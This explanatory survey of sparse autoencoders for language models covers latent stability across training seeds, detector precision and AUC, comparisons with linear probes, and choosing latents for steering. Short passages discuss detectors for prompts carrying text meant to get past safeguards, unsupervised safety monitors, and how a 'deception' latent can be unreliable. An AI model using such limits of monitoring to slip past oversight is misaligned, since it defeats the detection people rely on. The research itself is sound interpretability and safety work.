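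A synthetic experiment shows how a latent could fail to reappear after retraining. The researchers built 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features drawn from a known set of 100. Eighty of the features had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. When several features from the plane are present at once, many other combinations could have produced the same activation. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The plane itself was still much more similar between runs than chance would predict.

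The experiment shows that crowded subspaces are enough to cause seed dependence, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that crowding causes all the seed dependence in language models. Concepts that lie on a circle, like the days of the week, would have a similar effect.

As a control, the group trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable over a wide range of thresholds, but many labels still scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random models. Checking for reappearance thus detects a failure that labelling scores miss. A latent that reappears may still be mixed, however, because hedging can produce the same mixed latent in every run.

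### The sparsity rule and the amount of training

The choice of activation rule has a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
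| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of $k$.) ReLU with an L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable latents, but with 91 active latents it explains slightly less variance than TopK does with 32. JumpReLU offers a better tradeoff. When it explains 0.902 of the variance, it has a third as many unstable latents as TopK but uses 13 more active latents per token.

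More training makes latents more stable up to a point. In the main TopK setup, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the latents have stabilised.

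The matching rule also affects how many latents appear to recur. At 5 million tokens, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, but only 2% were similar enough to count as shared. When similarity is low, this agreement can mean almost nothing. For example, one matched pair had the labels "the word *average*" and "mathematical formatting".

Ghosh and colleagues' results probably understate seed dependence, because their SAEs seem to have started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs they describe in detail have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

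### SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues found that far fewer latents matched between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes than between SAEs of the same size. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. When the two SAEs were the same size, 94% of latents had a match. This is higher than most of the figures above, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to these SAEs being smaller and using ReLU.

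Some of the extra latents contain information that the smaller SAE lacks. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all such latents to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. Other latents in the larger SAE represent the same information as the smaller SAE's latents, but in a different way. Adding one of these while keeping its counterparts tends to make reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE counts the same information twice. Leask and colleagues instead replace the counterparts with the new latent, a procedure they call stitching.

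Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents, although they add no information.

The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from about four parts. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

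Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of SAE yields a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for a given task. The evidence that small SAEs miss features is strong, but the evidence that features can be divided further is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction could be specific to Einstein. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

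### Pooling latents from several runs

If many latents recur across seeds, a researcher can collect them into one SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, leaving out any with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then counted how often each pooled latent appeared in the source SAEs, built a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent, and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

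The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had few unstable latents. It scored slightly higher than the ordinary SAE at predicting concepts from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at auto-interpretability (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two editing tests, which measure whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue (0.258 against 0.269) and whether removing one class's latents leaves other classes unaffected (0.090 against 0.107).

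Pooling therefore avoids the drop in reconstruction quality that comes with ReLU, but it requires training several SAEs to get one. The brief final training also made some latents less likely to match those in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling has a more modest use in editing, where researchers can use it to identify latents that also appeared in other runs and prefer them when there is a choice.

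### Whether consistency should be a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

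$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl|\cos\bigl(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\bigr)\bigr|$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents in each SAE, $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the two sets of decoder directions, and $\pi$ is a pairing. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. This score is an average over pairs, so it doesn't give the share of latents that matched. With a matching threshold of 0.7, all latents would pass if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, but a quarter would fail if three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.2. The score would be 0.80 in both cases.

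Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct the same activations perfectly with at most $k$ active latents, and that in each SAE no two such sets of latent activations give the same reconstruction. If the data cover enough combinations of latents, the two SAEs must have the same decoder directions, apart from their order and scale. With $m$ latents, $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples are enough to guarantee this. That is 940,800 examples for 16 latents with three active, and a number with more than 350 digits for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Fewer examples may be enough, but real SAEs also don't meet the theorem's assumption of perfect reconstruction. They accept that for language models a high score is evidence of approximate consistency, not a guarantee.

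Their synthetic experiments also show the limits of PW-MCC. With 160 latents for 80 true features, SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues explain that several latents compete to represent one feature, so different runs can learn different but valid ones. However, the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 latents in the best pairing, while the comparison between runs uses all 160, so the surplus latents could account for much of the gap.

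Seed dependence leads Paulo and Belrose to doubt that there is a single list of features to find. They see an SAE as one useful way of dividing activation space. The loss function has many local optima, and in their experiments larger SAEs overlapped less across seeds. Song and colleagues reply, in the 2025 version of their paper, that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are shown to be stable. They accept a single training run for exploration, but want evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety.

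The two groups agree more on the facts than this suggests. In the 2025 version, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest, which is compatible with a shared set of common latents and many rare ones that vary between runs. But the groups disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU on Pythia-160M, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Part of the conflict may arise because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had more latents that rarely fired, and PW-MCC weights all latents equally.

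Measuring consistency makes the most sense for people who design SAEs or publish them for others to use. Song and colleagues say that for a one-off project, the money may be better spent on longer training. They also warn that consistent latents can still give a plausible but wrong account of the model.

### Editing with one fixed SAE

A latent found with only one training seed can still be a good choice for steering if it passes direct tests of what it does. Its decoder direction is fixed once training ends, and adding that direction to a given activation has the same effect however the researcher found it. Anyone with the same model, SAE and settings can repeat the edit.

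A change in latents does not necessarily make editing worse, either. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, scores on several editing tests did not rise steadily with the amount of data, even though the latents came to match the reference SAE much more closely. Jedryszek and Crook, however, saw stability and steering improve together on Pythia-70M. A penalty on large weights raised the proportion of surviving latents that were shared from under 2% to about 35%, and the success rate of steering from 6% to 13%. The penalty also removed about 90% of the latents, and they suspect that this pruning explains most of the benefit.

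Seed dependence undermines any claim that goes beyond the one SAE. A successful edit with an unstable latent shows that its direction affects the model, but not that the model uses that direction as a unit. Failing to find a latent for deception in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. If an SAE has only one latent labeled "deception", ablating it may leave much of the concept in place, because another SAE might have divided the same region into different latents.

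An edit also doesn't carry over when someone replaces the SAE. Suppose the closest latent in the new SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the old one. Steering with it at the same strength moves the activation only half as far in the old direction and adds a perpendicular shift 0.87 times the size of the original edit. The researcher could keep using the old vector, which still works if the model hasn't changed. If they switch to the new latent, they have to test its label, when it fires and the effects of the edit again.

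A few extra training runs are enough to identify the least stable latents, but not to confirm which are the most stable. With four retrained SAEs, a latent that reappears half the time has only a 6% chance of appearing in all four. A latent that reappears 75% of the time has a 32% chance, so appearing in all four doesn't prove that a latent is stable. It also helps to run the original latent and each match on the same texts, since two latents with similar decoder directions can still fire in different places.

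## Using a latent to detect a concept

A latent has a separate activation on every token, and a detector has to turn these into a single yes or no for the whole text. Suppose someone wants to use a latent labelled "requests for medical advice" to find such requests among users' messages. A simple method is to flag a message if the latent's highest activation on any token is above a threshold. They set the threshold on one set of labelled messages and count the errors on another. They then repeat the count on kinds of text that neither set contained, such as messages in another language.

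Recall is the share of concept-containing messages that the detector flags. It resembles sensitivity, but is measured on real messages rather than imitations of the latent's examples. Inconsistent firing lowers recall because the detector misses some of the requests. Precision is the share of flagged messages that contain the concept. It falls when the latent has mixed meaning, since a latent that also responds to recipes will flag recipes.

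### Why rare concepts produce many false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a million messages contain the concept, and the detector flags 60% of these and 0.5% of the rest. It raises 600 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so its precision is 600/5,595, or about 11%. On a test set with 1,000 messages that contain the concept and 1,000 that don't, the same detector would raise 600 correct alarms and only 5 false ones, so its precision would be about 99%.

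Suppose 4,000 of the false alarms are recipes. The table compares three changes to the detector. One stops it from flagging recipes. Another makes it fire more consistently, so it misses 100 requests instead of 400. The last adds a second latent, which finds half of the missed requests but also flags a different 0.5% of the other messages.

| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
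| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 600 | 4,995 | 60% | 11% |
| No longer flags recipes | 600 | 995 | 60% | 38% |
| Fires more consistently | 900 | 4,995 | 90% | 15% |
| Second latent added | 800 | 9,990 | 80% | 7% |

When the concept is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. To reach 50% precision at the original recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 600 of the 999,000 messages without the concept, or 0.06%. A test set with 1,000 such messages is too small to check that rate, because the detector would produce only 0.6 false alarms on average.

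The latent is also more likely to flag a long message by mistake than a short one. If it fires by mistake on one token in 10,000, and the mistakes are independent, it will flag 0.5% of 50-token messages but almost 10% of 1,000-token messages. A threshold set on short messages may therefore be much too low for long ones.

Low precision can be acceptable if a slower and more accurate check follows. That check would examine 5,595 messages instead of a million, but it couldn't recover the 400 requests the latent missed.

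Many studies report the AUC (also called AUROC), which is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare the concept is, so a detector for a rare concept can have a high AUC but low precision. If the scores of messages with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 would mean about 1,200 false alarms in the example at 60% recall, and a precision of 33%. At the same recall, an AUC of 0.9 would mean about 59,000 false alarms and a precision of 1%.

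### Latents chosen as reasoning detectors

A common way to find a latent for a concept is to compare texts that contain the concept with texts that don't, and pick the latents whose activations differ most. But the chosen latents may respond to some other difference between the two sets. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They compared worked solutions and explanations with ordinary web text, and took the 100 latents that best separated the two in each combination of model, layer and dataset.

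The researchers then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, depending on the combination. Some of these increases were small, and the shares are higher because the researchers classified each latent by its strongest response to several kinds of insertion. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large increase.

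For 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted tokens, Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each one detected and wrote texts to test it. Some texts contained no reasoning but imitated the suspected pattern, such as the opening "Let's break down". These counted as false alarms if they activated the latent to at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. Other texts paraphrased reasoning that had activated the latent, and these counted as misses if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. All 248 latents had both kinds of failure. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find them, so the experiment shows that such failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary text.

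Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours superficial cues. Suppose that an activation contains a cue, such as the word "wait", at strength 1, and that the rest of the reasoning has the same total length but is spread evenly over 100 other directions, at 0.1 each. If all these directions are at right angles and each has its own latent, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ lowers each latent's value by 0.2 and sets values below 0.2 to zero. The cue's latent is left at 0.8, and the other 100 are zero. This idealised case shows how a latent could separate reasoning from other text very well while detecting only a habit of wording.

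### Detecting whether a question can be answered

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests whether a latent found using one kind of text also works on others. The concept is answerability, meaning whether the model has enough information to answer a question. The researchers searched Gemma 2 SAEs with 131,000 latents for latents that detect answerability, using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the residual stream with the same questions.

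On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. The researchers then tried both on four other datasets:

- On IDK, which resembles SQuAD, a few of the top latents matched the probe.
- On equations, some of which had an unknown variable, several latents and the probe did well at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20.
- On questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, a few latents did well at layer 31 and the probe did badly.
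- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the top latents did badly.

When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy in each one. But at layer 20, the latents that worked for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones the SQuAD search found. The model may represent answerability differently in each setting, or the SAE may have split one concept among several latents. Either way, a user who has labels for only one setting can't tell which latent will work in another. Probes had a similar problem, as their accuracy on new datasets varied considerably with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train them.

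Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. The researchers also tested five variations of the SQuAD template, for example replacing "Passage" and "Question" with "Text" and "Query", and neither the latents nor the probe were sensitive to the changes in wording. Small changes to an input can alter SAE readings in other settings, but here the researchers read the latents' scores before the activation rule, which may have made the scores steadier.

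### Comparisons with ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of SAE detectors with other classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two answers. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

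With many SAEs and tasks, some SAE detector will beat the baselines by luck. To avoid counting such wins, Kantamneni and colleagues selected methods as someone would in practice. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE detectors added. With plenty of balanced data, the second procedure picked an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

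The researchers had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, because a detector built from a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But SAEs gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, a plain logistic regression on the activations did at least as well on average as the SAE detector. Logistic regression also often did better on eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

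One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on the same prompts translated into French. The phrase activated the latent most strongly in English and not at all in French, which a user could not have learned from the label.

Removing latents with irrelevant labels helped only a little. OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task, and the researchers kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the AUC had fallen when the texts changed. Latents that failed to carry over to new text seem to have caused more of the drop than latents that were irrelevant from the start.

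The choice of baseline can also make SAEs look better than they are. A detector that reads only a text's last token may miss information that appears earlier. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE detectors each latent's highest activation over the whole text, the share of tasks on which they beat last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

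Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B. The training set had about 4,000 messages, some with added text meant to get past the model's safeguards. A further 3,850 test messages came from other datasets and had different text added. Some looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful-sounding text in capital letters.

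A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of messages and 0.999 on new kinds. The best single latent could not separate even the training messages well. A group of about 20 latents could, and it also worked on held-out messages of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar messages but by 0.048 on new ones. Their other possible explanations are that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE learned the relevant concepts badly, or that its latents represent misleading cues just as well as real ones.

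The SAE did help them find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated the training messages responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before comparing methods, so the probe also benefited from what they had learned from the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human-written and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find it without an SAE, by looking at which tokens most activated an ordinary probe.

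Google DeepMind's team gave its SAE research lower priority after these and other disappointing results. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that detection is a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe trained on labelled examples. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so performing much worse than a probe still counts against SAEs. Marks's argument limits what we can conclude about how well SAEs describe a model when a probe outperforms them, but Nanda's point matters more to someone who only needs a detector.

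### Where SAE detectors do better

The strongest practical counterexample is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, an interpretability company, built detectors for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. It trained the detectors on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy, then tested them on real ones. A classifier using many SAE latents from Llama 3.1 8B had better recall on the real messages than any of the probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed it.

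Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real text may have been larger than in other studies. Its SAE was relatively narrow, with eight latents per dimension, which may reduce feature splitting. The detectors also classified individual tokens instead of whole messages, and much of the text was Japanese. On English text alone, the SAE detector did not beat the activation probe. A smaller language model trained directly for the task matched the SAE detector at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and did better when partial matches counted.

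*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector for answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model has received. RAGLens picks the latents that carry the most information about whether an answer is faithful to the documents, learns a separate curve for each from activation to risk, and adds up the results, so a user can see how much each latent contributed to an alarm. On answers from Llama 2 7B in the RAGTruth benchmark, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method. Some earlier methods also use the model's internal state, but RAGLens differs from them in more than its use of an SAE, so the comparison doesn't show how much the latents themselves helped.

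SAEs may have a clearer advantage when there are no examples of what the detector should find. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe texts and flag any text that looks unusual. Using SAE latents instead of raw activations raised one method's average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. An ordinary probe can't be trained in this setting because it needs both safe and unsafe examples.

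Where labels are available, results from 2026 mostly agree with the earlier negative ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares detectors on synthetic activations with known features, using F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high. Trained probes averaged 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. Since this gap appears on synthetic data, the noise and ambiguity of real text can't be the only reason SAEs do worse than probes. The probes' average AUC was 0.9999, which again shows that AUC can make a detector look better than F1 does.

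*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses an even simpler baseline, the coordinates that a standard matrix decomposition finds in the activations. Using labels to pick one of these coordinates worked better than picking a trained latent in all 18 settings, with AUC higher by 0.0002 to 0.18. The settings covered only nine combinations of model and task, and the SAEs were small (1,024 latents each).

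### Choosing between one latent, several latents and a probe

Detecting a concept with a single latent takes few labelled examples, because the user only has to choose the latent and set its threshold. This also leaves little room to fit mistakes in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found this with a latent for ungrammatical text. The combined vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent did better than a classifier using 128 latents, which did better than a probe on the raw activations. Over all sentences, the three methods were about equally accurate.

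Several latents together can detect a concept that the SAE has split up, or whose general latent fails to fire on some texts because of absorption. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested an SAE for Gemma 2 2B on the same 113 tasks and measured an average accuracy of 76.3% with one latent and 80.0% with five. These figures changed by only about 0.2 percentage points with other random seeds, so the gain is not noise. But if the detector flags a text whenever any of the latents fires, the false alarms add up, as in the table above. A trained classifier can avoid some of them by giving latents different weights. For example, a negative weight on a recipe latent could cancel the false alarms from recipes. Training the classifier requires more labels, and Smith and colleagues' results show that the combination may still fail on new text.

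A probe can use everything in the activation, including information that the SAE leaves in its error term. A probe is usually the best of the three options if there are labelled examples of the concept that resemble the texts to be monitored. It also takes the least compute, because it doesn't require an SAE. Latents are more useful when such examples are missing, or when developers are auditing a model and don't yet know which concepts to look for.

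Someone with an SAE and labelled examples can build all three detectors from the same data. The fairest way to choose among them is to set each one's threshold to give the recall the task requires, then compare false alarms on a large sample of the text the detector will monitor.

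## Choosing what to edit

A latent that reliably detects a concept can still be a poor choice for editing, because the result of an edit depends on how the latent's decoder direction affects the rest of the model.

### Why an edit spreads

Suppose someone steers by adding 10 units of a latent's decoder direction, and a neighbouring latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it. The edit moves the activation 10 × 0.4 = 4 units along the neighbour's direction. If the neighbour's encoder row points the same way as its decoder direction, its score also rises by 4. A neighbour that scored −1 and needs a score of 2 to fire would now be active at 3, although the text had not changed. Ablating the first latent when it was active at 5 would instead lower the neighbour's score by 2.

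Most pairs of latents overlap much less. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the same edit would move an unrelated latent by only about 0.2 units. That is rarely enough to activate it, so a few close neighbours usually matter more than thousands of distant ones. Activating a close neighbour may be harmless, though. Someone steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge may not mind if a latent for suspension bridges also activates.

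The edit then passes through the later layers. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates its effect on latent $j$ of an SAE at a later layer as

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j(x)^{\top} d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the edited latent, $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, and $u_j(x)$ is the activation of the later latent when the edited layer's activation vector is $x$. The gradient $\nabla u_j(x)$ gives the direction in which a small change to $x$ would raise $u_j$ fastest. If its dot product with $d_i$ is 0.3 in one text and −0.1 in another, an edit with $\alpha = 10$ raises the later latent by about 3 in the first text and lowers it by about 1 in the second.

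The gradient varies because the later layers process each text differently. A neuron that carries the edit forward in one text may be off in another. Attention moves information between different tokens in different texts. Transformer layers also rescale their input to a standard size, so a large edit shrinks the activation's other components. If an activation has length 20 and the edit adds 10 units at right angles to it, the total length becomes 22.4, and after rescaling the other components are about 11% smaller.

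The formula holds only for small edits. A latent well below its threshold has zero gradient, so the formula predicts no change for an edit of any strength, even though a strong edit could switch the latent on.

### Latents that detect a concept but don't produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent one score for how closely it follows the input and another for how much it affects the output. Both scores use the same list of tokens. To build it, the researchers apply the model's output matrix to the latent's decoder direction, which gives a logit (a score before conversion to a probability) for every possible next token, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. These are the tokens the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output without passing through later layers.

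The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers steer strongly with the latent on the prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model then ranks highest. They compute

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. On a neutral prompt $P_{\text{original}}$ is close to zero, so a single run of the model is enough to estimate the score.

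One latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its listed tokens are forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Choosing latents by the words that activate them would select latents like the first and miss those like the second.

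Across 6,800 latents from two sizes of Gemma 2, high input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Latents in the middle tended to score low on both. A few scored high on both, but they often promoted words that follow the concept instead of words that express it. Steering with a latent for "contact", for example, made the model write "lenses".

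Arad and colleagues then counted how many listed tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random did not change the average. The improvement is partly due to using the same list of tokens for both the output score and the measure of success. A latent that makes the model write about hair without using any listed word would score low on both.

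A latent can also detect a symbol for a behaviour without helping to produce it. Suppose developers train a model to adopt a personality described by numbers in its prompt, such as 0.9 for anxiety. A latent whose activation rises with that number may represent large numbers rather than control the model's anxiety. In that case, steering with it would not make the model more anxious. Before choosing the latent, developers can check for this by comparing its decoder direction with a direction that has already made the model's writing more anxious.

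### Interpretability scores and steering

SAEs with more interpretable latents steer slightly better on average. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five SAE types and six sparsity levels. They compared each SAE's auto-interpretability score with its steering score from *AxBench*. A language model judge gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

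The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in SAEs with about 50 active latents (0.54) and absent in those with 520 or more, although there were only 15 SAEs at each level of sparsity. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the latents with the best labels within one SAE are also the best to steer with.

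Wang and colleagues also propose a way to choose latents, which they call Δ Token Confidence. In its best version, it measures how much steering changes the probability of the model's most likely next token:

$$\Delta C = \ln p_{\text{top}}^{\text{before}} - \ln p_{\text{top}}^{\text{after}}$$

If the top probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, $\Delta C$ is 1.61. The researchers keep latents with large changes in either direction. Without selection, the three models' average steering scores were 0.13–0.17. Choosing by output score raised them to 0.23–0.29, and choosing by Δ Token Confidence raised them to 0.29–0.40.

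They report this as a 52.5% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Dividing one method's scores by the other's gives improvements of 13% to 41%. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which would inflate the result if they used the same tests for choosing the subset and reporting the result. The measure ignores meaning, since a latent that turns text into nonsense can change the top probability as much as one that introduces the right concept.

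After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted steering. The correlation was 0.08, not significantly different from zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and found a correlation of −0.07. The 2026 paper says that the correlation can turn negative, but none of the negative values it reports is significant. Among TopK SAEs, the correlation stayed clearly positive, at 0.47.

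### One latent with different effects

A latent can affect the output strongly but push it in a different direction in each text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure this. FEGA runs the model twice on each of many texts where the latent is active, once with the SAE's reconstruction and once with the same reconstruction minus that latent. The difference in logits is the latent's effect on that text. Both runs leave out the SAE's error term, so it can't account for the difference.

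They then scale each effect to length 1, which gives vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for $n$ texts, and average the similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A value near 1 means removing the latent changes the output in the same way everywhere. A value near zero can mean the effects are unrelated, or that they point one way in half the texts and the opposite way in the rest. FEGA therefore also checks for a shared axis, a few distinct clusters of effects, or a small subspace that contains most of them. If it finds no such structure, it classifies the effects as diffuse. A latent with opposite effects would be especially risky to steer with, because the same edit would make a word more likely in some texts and less likely in others.

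Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what the latent does. Some latents are "value-like" and carry fixed information, such as facts about Paris. Others are "pointer-like" and support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one copying task, the prompt is a string of random words in which a sequence appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed the sequence the first time. A latent that helps with this would make a different word more likely in every prompt.

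In a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels from the prompt, removing nine pointer-like latents of a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at about 94%. But the effects of pointer-like latents on the output were mostly diffuse. The effects of value-like latents more often lay in a small subspace, though it usually had several dimensions. Very few latents of either kind affected the output in a single consistent direction.

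The right answer in the copying task changes from prompt to prompt, so scattered effects are expected there and don't show that the latents are polysemantic. Ablating these latents may be a good way to stop the model from copying, but adding one won't make it write about any particular subject. The experiments cover only ablation in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, so steering with a latent on texts where it was inactive could give a different pattern.

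### Predicting which latents will edit cleanly

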